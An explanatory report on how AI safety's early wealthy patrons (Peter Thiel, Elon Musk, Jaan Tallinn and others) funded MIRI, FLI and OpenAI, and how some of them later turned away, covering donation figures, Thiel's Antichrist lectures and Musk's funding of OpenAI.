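# How AI safety's early wealthy patrons turned away, founded rivals or collapsed, and what it cost the field

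## Who paid for AI safety in its first years

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm, up to human extinction. It took shape as a field around 2000, and for about two decades it depended mainly on gifts from a few people who got rich from software, online payments and, later, cryptocurrency. A patron here is a wealthy person whose gifts pay for a large share of an organisation or of a whole field.

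Several of the best-known patrons turned away or lost their money. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, later denounced the people he had funded. Elon Musk helped start OpenAI, left it and built a competing laboratory. Sam Bankman-Fried lost his fortune when FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in a fraud. Vitalik Buterin, who invented the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, distanced himself from an institute to which he had given a large sum. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, kept giving but narrowed what he would fund. These changes mattered so much because the field was tiny when the first patrons arrived and had few other sources of money.

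### A small field, mostly outside universities

Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists only a handful of organisations for 2000 to 2015. A couple were based at universities, such as the Future of Humanity Institute, founded at Oxford in 2005. The two most important to the story of the patrons, MIRI and FLI, were independent nonprofits.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was known until 2013 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it on 27 July 2000, and the Atkinses provided the first money. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes its early mission, which was to build a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Warning others about dangerous AI later became the larger part of its work. MIRI moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco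 Bay Area in 2005 and ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012. Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning well, in 2009. MIRI sold the conference at the end of 2012 and then put most of its effort into mathematical research.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) came much later, in 2014, and works on AI and other extreme risks. It became known in 2015 through a conference in Puerto Rico, which MIRI helped to organise, and an open letter on AI. Musk pledged it $10 million that January, about six times what MIRI spent in the whole of 2015. FLI has since become the larger of the two. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* gives its 2024 revenue as $21.3 million.

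Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, supplied the field with many of its staff and donors. The connection dates back to at least June 2010. By then, according to GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), readers of that charity evaluator's blog had asked several times about the value of donating to MIRI. GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky interviewed MIRI's staff in 2011 and published a long criticism of the organisation in 2012. He later led Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that advises Moskovitz's foundation and was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In 2016 Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area and gave MIRI $500,000.

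The lack of grant money in the first decade is weak evidence that conventional research funders rejected AI safety work, because MIRI began applying for grants only in late 2013. It received none in the year to February 2014, leaving aside Google's grants programme. Better evidence comes from a 2016 review in which Open Philanthropy considered MIRI "likely to draw less funding from traditional sources" than most research it could support, because MIRI stood outside mainstream academia and its topics often fitted no academic subfield. Open Philanthropy also had difficulty finding referees. It commissioned seven computer science professors and a graduate student to assess MIRI's papers, and for one paper could find only a single outside reviewer with the right background.

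Open Philanthropy reviewed five papers and results from about 18 months of MIRI's work, and judged them to be what one might expect of an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student over one to three years. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made real progress. Open Philanthropy also thought that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem. An ordinary science funder would very likely have declined on this evidence, but a rich individual who found the argument persuasive could give without a panel's approval.

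### MIRI's budgets and its largest donors

MIRI is the only one of these organisations with accounts that cover most of the period, and the early ones are thin. A prospective donor went through its tax filings for 2002 to 2009 in a LessWrong essay, *SIAI* (2011), and found a balance of about $32,000 at the end of 2004. Donations rose from 2006, when large donors arrived. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000, and their combined $323,000 made up most of that year's donations. The prospective donor had expected a broad base of small donors and admitted being quite wrong. In 2009 MIRI reported that a contractor had stolen $118,803, more than two months of its spending in 2010.

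From 2010 the yearly figures are available in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, part of the news organisation's database of nonprofit tax returns.

| Year | Contributions | Total revenue | Expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $756,002 | $914,898 | $644,669 |
| 2011 | $664,211 | $946,356 | $955,744 |
| 2012 | $1,006,055 | $1,633,946 | $1,314,099 |
| 2013 | $1,329,419 | $1,722,383 | $702,093 |
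| 2014 | $1,237,556 | $1,127,845 | $947,787 |
| 2015 | $1,584,114 | $1,659,357 | $1,652,563 |

Over those six years MIRI spent about $6.2 million, which bought very little by the standards of a technology company. MIRI's staff told GiveWell (2011) that it had four full-time employees on salaries between roughly $36,000 and $80,000, plus a group of fellows who received room and board and, in some cases, $1,500 a month.

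Donor concentration is the share of an organisation's or a field's money that comes from its largest giver or givers. At MIRI it was high, though it did not stay fixed on one person. In that same conversation the staff put the past year's income at $500,000 to $700,000, of which $250,000 came from Thiel. That makes his share somewhere between 36 and 50 per cent. Three years later he gave the same amount and it counted for far less. MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) breaks down the income from March 2013 to February 2014:

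- $525,000 from Jed McCaleb, a developer of cryptocurrency systems, in the currency XRP
- $250,000 from Thiel
- $100,000 from Jaan Tallinn
- $690,000 from all other individuals, including matching money from their employers
- $94,000 in donated goods or services and small affiliate schemes

MIRI had become less dependent on Thiel, but not much less dependent on a few rich donors. Thiel's share had fallen to about 15 per cent, while McCaleb alone now accounted for nearly a third and the three named donors together for a little over half.

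MIRI's funding looked healthier in the summer of 2015. Soares (2015), its executive director, reported that the summer fundraiser had raised $631,957 from 263 donors. It was MIRI's largest fundraiser until then and brought in about 40 per cent of the year's contributions.

MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first heard of it. Of about 35 who answered, 21 named Yudkowsky's blog posts and four named his Harry Potter fan fiction. MIRI found it very hard to win over people who had not already spent time around effective altruism or the online discussion of AI risk, so it decided to keep looking for new donors inside those circles. That was a sensible use of a small staff's time, but it made the supply of large donors depend on which wealthy people already read a few particular websites.

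### Jaan Tallinn's continued giving

Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped develop Skype and the file-sharing service Kazaa, arrived about five years after Thiel. From 21 December 2010 to 20 January 2011, he and another donor, Edwin Evans, matched other people's gifts to MIRI dollar for dollar, up to $125,000. He later co-founded FLI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge.

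Tallinn has kept giving. The 30 April 2026 version of MIRI's *Top Contributors* credits him with $1,631,447, almost the same as the Thiel Foundation's $1,627,000, but lists him as a recent contributor and the foundation as a past one. An older edition credits him with $1,085,447, so MIRI has added $546,000 to his total since then. That older edition dates from 2021 or later, because it already shows Buterin's present total, which includes a large gift he made that year.

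Tallinn gave more through other organizations than he did directly. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit, made grants with his money from 2017 until the Survival and Flourishing Fund took over in 2019. Timelines Wiki estimates that his grants for 2021, many of them for AI safety, came to $15 million to $20 million. It attributes the jump to a pledge he had made in 2020 combined with a steep rise in the price of Ethereum. Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders* puts the fund's total grants since 2019 at $141 million, primarily from Tallinn, but it is a secondary compilation, so the figure is best treated as rough.

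MIRI has received $3,372,000 from the fund. In MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, individuals gave $1.8 million directly and the fund matched $1.6 million of it, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*. Tallinn's money was backing a matching offer about thirteen times the size of his first, which he had made fifteen years earlier. His record is good evidence that an early patron can stay for the long run, but it does less to ease the worry about concentration, since nearly half of the money in that fundraiser still came from a single source.

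### What a gift commits a donor to

Press coverage often reports a pledge as a gift already made, though the money has only been promised. Charities can sometimes enforce a written pledge in court, but they seldom want to sue a donor. Many pledges are also conditional. Thiel's first big offer to MIRI, in the winter of 2005–06, was to match other donations up to $100,000. He would have owed nothing if nobody else had given, but the drive reached the full amount.

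Payments can be slippery too when they are not in cash. MIRI counted McCaleb's XRP at $525,000, the market value when he gave it. By 27 March 2014 it had sold about a quarter of its holding for roughly $227,000, well above the original valuation. Prices also fall: ProPublica has MIRI losing $129,329 on asset sales in 2014, which is why revenue that year came out lower than contributions. (The summary does not name the assets, so XRP is only a likely explanation.)

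Gifts also differ in what the recipient may do with the money. The recipient can spend an unrestricted gift, which grantmakers usually call general support, on whatever it judges most useful, including rent. A restricted gift must go to the purpose the donor named. MIRI has had both kinds from Open Philanthropy. The EA Forum entry on MIRI lists several grants for general support and one, from 2018, for an AI safety retraining programme.

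Once the money has arrived, the recipient's board normally controls it, subject to any such restriction. A patron who wants a lasting say usually gets it through a seat on that board. One commenter on *siai fundraising*, an early draft of the 2011 essay about MIRI's finances, referred to MIRI's "majority-donor board". Evans, who had shared the matching offer with Tallinn, was MIRI's chairman by 2014.

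Any donor can stop giving, which gives it power over the recipient even without a board seat. In 2016, for example, Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers, but chose a single grant of $500,000. It expected to renew the grant the following year, and warned that it was unlikely to keep renewing two or three years on unless it saw a stronger case for the research. A recipient in that position has to plan around the funder's next decision, even though the funder cannot take back what it has paid.

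A sudden loss of funding does less harm to an organization with larger reserves. At the end of 2011, MIRI's net assets would have covered about five months of spending at that year's rate. By the end of 2015, they would have covered about sixteen months.

Patrons stop giving for different reasons. A reversal is when a patron comes to oppose the aims he once funded. A defection is when he withdraws his support or funds a rival effort, whether or not his stated beliefs have changed. He can defect without a reversal, for instance by repeating the same warnings about AI while funding a competitor to the people he used to support. The same term does not fit all of Thiel, Musk, Bankman-Fried, Buterin and Moskovitz, and for some neither term may fit, because a patron who stops giving when he goes bankrupt may not have changed his mind.

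The table lists the early patrons in order of appearance. MIRI names only donors who gave $5,000 or more and want to be listed, and its totals for recent donors include matching funds that their gifts attracted.

| Patron | Early gift or pledge | Total MIRI lists, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Brian and Sabine Atkins | 2000: MIRI's first funding | Not listed |
| Peter Thiel | 2005–06: matching offer of up to $100,000 to MIRI | $1,627,000 |
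| Robert Zahra | 2007: $123,000 to MIRI | Not listed |
| Brian Cartmell | 2007: $75,000 to MIRI | $146,700 |
| Jaan Tallinn | 2010–11: matching offer of up to $125,000 to MIRI, with Evans | $1,631,447 |
| Edwin Evans | 2010–11: the same offer, with Tallinn | $639,196 |
| Jed McCaleb | 2013–14: XRP then worth $525,000 to MIRI | $773,137 |
| Elon Musk | 2015: pledge of $10 million to FLI | Not listed |

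## Peter Thiel: from funding MIRI to denouncing it

Peter Thiel gave MIRI about as much as Jaan Tallinn has, but he later turned against it. In September 2025 he told a San Francisco audience that in this century the Antichrist, the tyrant Christian tradition expects before the end of the world, would be "someone like Greta or Eliezer". He meant the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute he had supported for most of a decade.

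Thiel has become far more powerful since he started giving. Besides PayPal, he co-founded Palantir, a software company that works for the Pentagon and US immigration authorities, and he made the first outside investment in Facebook. He backed Donald Trump early and helped launch the political career of JD Vance, now vice president.

### What Thiel gave and when he stopped

Thiel's support began with the matching offer of winter 2005–06, and he joined MIRI's board of advisors in February 2006. According to the website Live Forever Club, he put up $200,000 in May 2007, half of a $400,000 matching fund, but the tax filing behind *SIAI* records only $125,000 from him for that year. Both figures could be right, because a matching offer only sets a maximum and some of the money may have arrived in a later tax year.

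Thiel's gifts with known dates, including $250,000 around 2010 and another $250,000 around 2013, total about $725,000. MIRI credits his foundation with $1,627,000. Three or four more years at $250,000 would account for the difference, though some of the difference may be other people's matching money.

Thiel's last gift probably reached MIRI in 2013 or 2014. An older edition of MIRI's donor list grouped together everyone who had given since 2015, and his foundation isn't in that group, though its total would have ranked third. Live Forever Club was already quoting the same $1,627,000 total in August 2019.

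Thiel still had money for charity. According to ProPublica's *The Thiel Foundation*, his foundation spent $7.9 million on charity in 2013, $11.2 million in 2014, $9.4 million in 2015 and $9.7 million in 2016. A gift of $250,000 was about 3 per cent of the 2013 total. Although Thiel had been MIRI's largest donor for a time, MIRI was never one of his larger commitments.

### The Singularity Summit and DeepMind

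Thiel also helped MIRI start the Singularity Summit in 2006, with Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author of the bestseller *The Singularity Is Near*. "Singularity" means the point at which machines smarter than people begin to set the pace of technological change. The first Summit was a free, one-day event at Stanford. The 2007 meeting cost about $101,600. MIRI began charging for admission and taking sponsors in 2008, and by 2010 the conference was making a surplus. Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist*, excerpted in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer*, describes the Summit as a prominent forum where AI researchers mixed with futurists and science fiction authors.

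It was also a place to meet investors. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg came to the 2010 Summit looking for money to start a company that would build general-purpose AI. According to Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021), Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel, whose venture capital firm became an early investor in the company, DeepMind. Google bought it in 2014. A charity worried about dangerous AI had thus helped one of the leading AI laboratories find its first backers, though Hassabis and Legg might well have found the money elsewhere.

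Thiel stayed close to MIRI's circle for some time after that. He spoke at the 2011 Summit in New York, and in 2012 he put $500,000 into MetaMed, a medical research service for wealthy clients. Michael Vassar had just stepped down as MIRI's president to co-found it.

### Thiel's account of losing faith

Thiel gave his account of the break in a talk to the Oxford Union in January 2023, transcribed in New Savanna's *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023). Around 2003, he said, people were still hopeful about AI. They wanted to build a computer smarter than any human, though they thought it would be dangerous and that making it friendly would take hard work. He remembered MIRI as "accelerationist", an organisation that wanted faster progress with a little care.

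By 2015, when he had got back in touch with many of the people involved, they no longer seemed to be pushing AI as hard. The group had turned into "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp", he said, after the festival in the Nevada desert. He felt that it had gone from transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits, to something "Luddite" that wanted to slow AI down. He then read out part of a post by Yudkowsky from April 2022, which announced that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity "die with slightly more dignity", as it was not going to solve the problem of controlling AI. Thiel said that this finally confirmed his suspicion. (Yudkowsky had published it on April Fools' Day, but his *AGI Ruin* made much the same case that June without the joke.)

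MIRI's early history, as Timelines Wiki records it, supports part of this. MIRI's founding mission was to create a self-improving AI, and from 2001 to 2003 it tried to develop a programming language for that purpose. In 2007 it hired Ben Goertzel as director of research, and the next year it helped him found OpenCog, a project to build a general AI. A donor who arrived in 2005 had good reason to think he was funding people who would build advanced AI.

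The word "accelerationist" is harder to defend. MIRI published guidelines on how to make AI friendly in 2001, four years before Thiel's first offer. Yudkowsky had worked out by about 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, and in 2005 he was writing chapters for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Thiel could have known about the danger from the start, and his Oxford talk suggests that he did.

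The date of 2015 also fits poorly with MIRI's history. By then MIRI had moved from running conferences to mathematical research, so it was certainly not rushing to build anything, but it was not yet known for wanting others to stop. Yudkowsky's public campaign to halt advanced AI began in earnest in 2023, and MIRI set up an AI governance team in 2024. Thiel may have noticed a change of mood early, or he may have projected MIRI's later views onto his memory of 2015. His foundation had probably stopped giving before 2015 anyway. In December 2015 he joined the backers of OpenAI, which promised both to build advanced AI and to make it safe, so he was evidently still willing to support people who talked about the risks if they were also building AI.

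His dislike had widened by 2024. On the podcast Conversations with Tyler, he contrasted medieval thinkers, who trusted the intellect and thought the will weak, with modern people, who partly believe the reverse. His example was an "effective altruist, East Bay rationalist", which describes much of MIRI's staff and donor base fairly well.

### The argument of the Antichrist lectures

Thiel gave four lectures on the Antichrist at San Francisco's Commonwealth Club in September and October 2025, having already spoken on the subject at Oxford, Harvard and the University of Austin. The Acts 17 Collective, a nonprofit that promotes Christianity in the technology industry, organised the lectures. Fortune's *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures at a club* (2025) reported beforehand that they would be off the record, but *The Washington Post* obtained audio of the whole series. *The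 Guardian*, Reuters and the newsletter The Nerd Reich, which published *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘*, obtained transcripts.

Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) gives the fullest account of Thiel's reasoning, which is roughly as follows.

1. The Antichrist wins a hearing by talking constantly about Armageddon. Thiel takes this from the warning in Matthew 24:6 about wars and rumours of wars.
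2. Frightened people want protection, so he promises "peace and safety", a phrase from 1 Thessalonians 5:3.
3. A promise to protect everyone from a global danger needs a government that nobody can defy. Thiel borrows the name Leviathan for it from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued in 1651 that people should submit to a supreme power to escape violence.
4. The Antichrist takes control of that government and uses it to rule the world. Nobody can escape, because there is no other country to go to.

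AI enters Thiel's argument because fear of technology is now the best source of Armageddon talk. Thiel said that a mad scientist would have made a good Antichrist in the 17th or 18th century, whereas today's would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". In the second lecture he called Yudkowsky, Thunberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who argue for world government. In his scheme, Yudkowsky is a follower who helps bring about the Antichrist's tyranny, rather than the Antichrist himself.

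Thiel thinks parts of the system already exist. He pointed to tax treaties, financial surveillance, sanctions and SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments, and complained that it had become "quite difficult to hide one's money". In his account, the opposing force is the *katechon*, a Greek word for the unnamed force that holds back the end in Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians. His main candidate for this role is the United States. But he admits that anything strong enough to hold off a world state is also strong enough to become one, a difficulty that The UnPopulist's *Peter Thiel Looks Everywhere for the Antichrist Except the Mirror* quotes at length. According to Reason, he refused to give a "systematic formula" for fighting the Antichrist and urged the audience to think for themselves.

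Lonsdale, a friend of Thiel's for almost 25 years, argues in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* that old religious models can help people think about new problems. A secular version of the argument would be that emergency powers tend to outlast the emergency, and that global ones would be the hardest to take back. That is a serious worry, and people who want a global halt to AI need an answer to it.

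In an essay for *The Atlantic*, which Gizmodo quotes, Yudkowsky called for an end to the race for superintelligence "by international treaty, reining in all the companies simultaneously". He and Thiel therefore agree that one country can't stop advanced AI alone. But Yudkowsky wants to stop one kind of research, so Thiel is wrong to call him an enemy of all science.

They also disagree about what a treaty would lead to. States have signed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons for decades without merging into one government. Thiel's side can reply that a ban on superintelligence would have to be more intrusive, since inspectors would need to watch data centres everywhere and someone would have to act against any country that refused. How much power that would take depends on how easy it is to hide the computing.

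The larger disagreement is over how dangerous AI is. Yudkowsky wants the treaty because he thinks current methods do not give anyone enough control over how a very capable AI turns out. If he is right that everyone would die, even a bad world government looks better, because people might one day overthrow it. If the danger is small or far off, it makes sense to fear world government more, as Thiel does. Thiel's case rests on scripture and political history, which cannot settle whether engineers can control a system smarter than they are.

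### Rome, Aspen and Nashville

Thiel took the lectures to Rome in March 2026, giving another four-part series, by invitation only, a few streets from the Vatican. Two Catholic universities publicly denied any involvement. Fortune (2026) quotes an article in *Avvenire*, a newspaper owned by the Italian bishops' conference, which argued that Thiel wanted to replace democracy with a "superplutocracy" and that his Antichrist could be anyone who limits progress.

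Fortune notes that Pope Leo XIV had spoken the previous December about how AI might affect children. In May, his first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, declared that AI "must be disarmed" and called for stronger international regulation. Thiel responded on 30 June at the Aspen Ideas Festival in Colorado, where he shared a stage with the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. In *Peter Thiel in Aspen*, a report for CNN, Walters writes that Thiel argued the letter might influence Americans but would have no effect in China, so it would slow only one side of the race. He therefore called the pope an agent of the Chinese Communists, and the audience laughed.

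In Aspen Thiel objected that the pope's appeal would bind only the country willing to listen, whereas in San Francisco he feared that a global agreement would succeed and become tyrannical. The two objections are compatible, since the first applies only if other countries don't comply, but together they leave very little regulation that Thiel could accept.

He went further in July with "The Pope and the Antichrist", an essay in the religious journal *First Things* suggesting that the late Pope Francis may have been the Antichrist. National Catholic Reporter notes that critics find his worldview closer to Cold War politics than to the traditional theology he claims it represents.

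The next series ran from 28 September to 19 October at the Masonic Temple in Nashville. Politico obtained recordings of the first lectures. According to Digi24's *Peter Thiel îi atacă dur pe Obama și pe Papa Leon*, a Romanian summary of Politico's report, Thiel accused both the pope and Barack Obama of using AI's unpopularity to make themselves more popular. Obama had recently urged Democrats to work out a fuller plan for AI. Thiel said the pope needed a popular cause to distract people from the Church's child abuse scandals. On the last night, according to Letters from Leo's *The Global Capital of Protestantism*, he told his Nashville audience not to leave finance, technology and politics to other cities, and to "get over your inferiority complex and fight".

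Thiel targeted a former president and the head of the Catholic Church, which gives some indication of how far concern about AI had spread beyond MIRI's circle.

### Three explanations for the break

MIRI's change of goals accounts for much of Thiel's later hostility. He had funded an institute that wanted to build a friendly AI, and by 2023 its best-known member opposed anyone building one. But that change can't explain why his funding stopped a decade earlier, when MIRI was still a small group doing mathematics.

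The second possibility is that Thiel changed, though his view on the value of faster technology seems to have changed little. Walters notes that Thiel and Fukuyama had also debated in 2012, and that Thiel's theme then was "technological stagnation". He was still giving to MIRI at the time. But he now weighs the dangers differently. He once paid people to work on making AI friendly and described the work as necessary, whereas he now treats warnings about AI as the first step toward tyranny. The religious framework also seems to have become much more prominent in his public life, as Relevant (2026) dates the lectures only to the last three years.

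His critics favour the third explanation, money. Gizmodo calls his theory self-serving because whatever he identifies with the Antichrist always threatens his business interests. *The UnPopulist* charges that Thiel fears an all-seeing state but has built surveillance tools for one. The columnist Ross Douthat raised a similar point with Thiel directly, suggesting that the Antichrist might find Palantir useful.

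The timing doesn't fit a simple financial explanation of Thiel's turn against MIRI. He already had Palantir when he started giving to MIRI, and he invested in DeepMind midway through his years as a donor, so for a long time he was happy to profit from AI while funding work on its risks. Regulation was a remote prospect then but is a real one now, and agreeing with MIRI would cost him far more than it did in 2010. That may well have made him more receptive to arguments against regulation, but a sincere opponent of world government would behave the same way, so we can't tell from his conduct how much the money matters.

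Thiel and MIRI probably wanted different things from the beginning. He seems to have been interested mainly in the AI and to have accepted the caution that came with it. MIRI became steadily more interested in the caution, and he drifted away before any open quarrel. In this report's terms, he had defected by about 2014, and his reversal was public by 2023.

### What MIRI lost and what the field now faces

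MIRI managed without Thiel's money. Its contributions rose by 28 per cent in 2015, the first full year after his gifts seem to have ended, and by Soares's account that summer's fundraiser alone raised two and a half times Thiel's usual $250,000 a year. Had he kept giving that amount from 2015 to 2025, MIRI would have received another $2.75 million, compared with the $15.9 million Open Philanthropy has given it. MIRI's 2025 fundraiser raised $3.4 million with matching funds, about twice what Thiel gave in all.

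The bigger loss may have been the money Thiel never offered. Tallinn went on to fund many other AI safety groups as his wealth grew, and Thiel could have afforded to do the same. But Thiel had already lost interest when he was giving $250,000 a year, so MIRI probably couldn't have got millions from him by handling him better.

He has also tried to talk Elon Musk, another of the field's early patrons, out of large-scale philanthropy. Reuters reported in October 2025, based on the lecture recordings, that Thiel had advised Musk to withdraw from the Giving Pledge, a public promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth. He warned Musk that the money would otherwise go to left-wing nonprofits chosen by Bill Gates. The pledge is not legally binding and does not commit Musk to AI safety, so it is unclear whether the advice cost the field any money.

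The lectures probably win few converts. *Peter Thiel has everything. Maybe he just wants to be 19 again* (2026), a first-hand account in The Blaze of a lecture in Nashville, describes a hall full of young men in coats and ties and suggests that most had come more for Thiel's wealth and technological success than for the prophecy. But David Gibson of Fordham University, whose analysis *Relevant* summarises, thinks the underlying worldview is "fairly standard-issue" American evangelicalism. If so, Thiel can put the case against AI regulation to many voters in terms they already know. Secrecy has helped to spread that case, and Thiel himself has remarked, according to *Relevant*, that shutting people out makes for good publicity.

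His closest known connection to government is Vance, who worked at Mithril Capital, an investment firm Thiel co-founded, and later entered politics with his support. In San Francisco, Thiel said he worried that Vance was "too close to the Pope". Letters from Leo's *JD Vance's Top Donor Suggests Pope Leo XIV is Tool of Antichrist* reports him saying he had urged Vance to ignore the pope on moral questions and just pray for him. This is good evidence that Thiel can get the vice president's attention, but it is not evidence that Vance took the advice, which concerned the pope's moral authority rather than a decision about AI.

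No bill, order or appointment on AI can be traced to Thiel's lectures. Even a policy that matched his views would be weak evidence of his influence, because other venture capitalists also oppose regulation, most of them without his arguments about the Antichrist. His attacks on the Church could also make him a less useful ally to Vance, who is a convert to Catholicism. Some Democrats looking ahead to the 2028 election have already begun to attack Vance over his ties to Thiel.

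## Elon Musk's gifts to AI safety and his break with OpenAI

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, gave far more than Thiel did. He pledged $10 million to FLI in January 2015, and FLI spent his money on a grant programme that pleased its other funder. He also gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. Those gifts led to a federal trial, at which Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of stealing a charity.

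### The FLI grant programme

Musk made his pledge after attending FLI's Puerto Rico conference, which Jaan Tallinn had paid for. CSER (2015), the Cambridge research centre that Tallinn co-founded, announced that most of the money would go to technical AI research and the rest to related work in fields such as economics, law and ethics.

FLI put about $6 million of the $10 million into a first call for proposals. The call offered project grants for individuals and small teams, and grants to found a centre on policy and forecasting. Nearly 300 applicants entered. AI experts reviewed the first round of applications, FLI invited the best applicants to a second round, and a panel chose the winners in late June. On 1 July 2015 FLI announced that 37 projects would share about $7 million, an average of roughly $190,000.

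According to Open Philanthropy, this was the first formal call for proposals in AI safety, and the first set of grants specifically for mainstream academics. MIRI had struggled for years to interest such academics. Three of the winning projects, including ones at Berkeley and Oxford, tried to get AI systems to learn what people want by observing human behaviour. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University worked on AI that could explain its decisions, and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Some projects dealt with more ordinary problems, including one on legal liability that would help decide who should be ticketed when a robot runs a red light (Vanian, 2015, *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer*).

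Musk had required FLI to pay out $2 million in each of three years, a condition that nearly kept it from spending the full $6 million. Applicants could ask for one, two or three years of funding, usually in equal yearly amounts, so every one-year project that FLI accepted would use up part of the first year's money and leave some of the later years' money unspent. Open Philanthropy persuaded many applicants with shorter projects to spread their work over a longer period.

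Open Philanthropy also added $1,186,000 of its own. Howie Lempel, one of its programme officers, had read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy concluded that $6 million would leave good proposals unfunded. Its grant made up about a sixth of the $7 million total, although Vanian counts the whole sum as part of Musk's gift. Without Open Philanthropy's money, some of the strongest proposals would have got nothing from the field's first open competition for research funding.

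Open Philanthropy was pleased with the outcome but thought that parts of the process had deterred applicants. FLI, which then relied entirely on volunteers, told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance, and it capped the share for university overheads at 15 per cent. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets were one reason, and that they might also explain why the winners included relatively little work on deep learning, the method behind most later AI progress.

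It is unclear whether Musk renewed the gift. Galef (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*, announced it for FLI as a single donation and mentioned no further money. The first call used only $6 million, so FLI could have made later grants from the remaining $4 million. By the end of 2015, Musk had taken on a much more expensive project.

### What OpenAI's donors promised and paid

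In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google already owned DeepMind, the laboratory that Thiel's firm had backed. The email is the earliest in the compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

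Altman and Musk founded OpenAI that December with Greg Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever. The nonprofit would try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The founders agreed that the technology should benefit the public, that they would seek to make it open source, and that "safety should be a first-class requirement". Unlike a gift to FLI, a gift to OpenAI paid for building advanced AI, in the hope that careful people would build it before careless ones did.

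Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk wrote in an email that this would sound "hopeless" next to Google's resources and that they should announce $1 billion, adding, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." OpenAI (2024) published the email in March 2024 in reply to his legal claims, and reported that the nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. The total, roughly $130 million, was about an eighth of the sum announced. Musk would have had to give about $870 million more to keep his promise.

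The best figure for Musk's own payments is $38 million, which appears in a January 2026 ruling by Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers (reproduced by FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*) and in most news reports of the trial. Musk gave $5 million a quarter during 2016 and 2017 and spent $12.7 million on rent for OpenAI's offices from September 2016 to September 2020. Subtracting the rent leaves about $25 million, or roughly five quarterly payments.

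Other accounts give higher numbers. Fortune (2025) reported about $45 million up to 2018, citing Musk's lawyer, and The Republic gives $40 million plus four Tesla cars. Payments after 2018 can't explain the gap between $38 million and $45 million, because the larger figure covers a shorter period. Four cars would not make up the difference either. The lawyer may have been repeating OpenAI's "less than $45M", which was only an upper limit.

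Musk gave about 30 per cent of everything the nonprofit raised, but his share was much higher in the early years. In notes from November 2017, partly published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Brockman recorded Musk as saying that he "didn't expect to be 70% of the cash contributions". Musk complained that OpenAI's website listed many backers who hadn't contributed, and said that Dustin Moskovitz had given money but never came in person. By the 70 per cent figure, OpenAI relied on Musk in 2017 about twice as heavily as MIRI had relied on Thiel, even though OpenAI had announced its funding as the joint commitment of a group.

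### Musk's terms for a for-profit company

OpenAI's costs grew faster than its donations. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that nearly all progress in AI came from running larger experiments, and that OpenAI needed ten times as many graphics chips within a month or two. In July he asked to go from 600 chips to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million, plus $5 million to $6 million to run them for a year. That alone would have taken most of what Musk was giving. Sutskever expected hardware costs to rise exponentially after that, although he thought AGI could be built with less than $10 billion of equipment.

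Musk agreed that OpenAI would need far more money. After a meeting on 13 July, Brockman wrote that Musk had said the nonprofit form was right at the beginning but perhaps no longer was. A week later Musk forwarded an article about China's AI plans and suggested it might be "another reason to change course". On 11 August an OpenAI program beat leading human players at the video game Dota 2, and Musk told the others it was time for the next step. OpenAI (2024) published these messages that December, while Musk was suing it, so the selection favours OpenAI. But the judge's order confirms the main points, and she noted that most of the facts in it were undisputed.

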